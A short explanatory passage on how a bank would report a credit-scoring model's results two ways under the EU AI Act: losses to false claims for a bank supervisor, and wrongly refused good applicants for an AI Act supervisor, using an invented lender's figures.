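The bank would have to report some results in two ways. A bank supervisor mainly cares about losses that could threaten the bank, so it would look at the 42,300 a month that the invented lender could lose to false claims. The AI Act also protects the people the model scores, so a European supervisor may care more about the good applicants the model refuses. The lender already measured both, but a bank that reported only profit would have to run its tests again.
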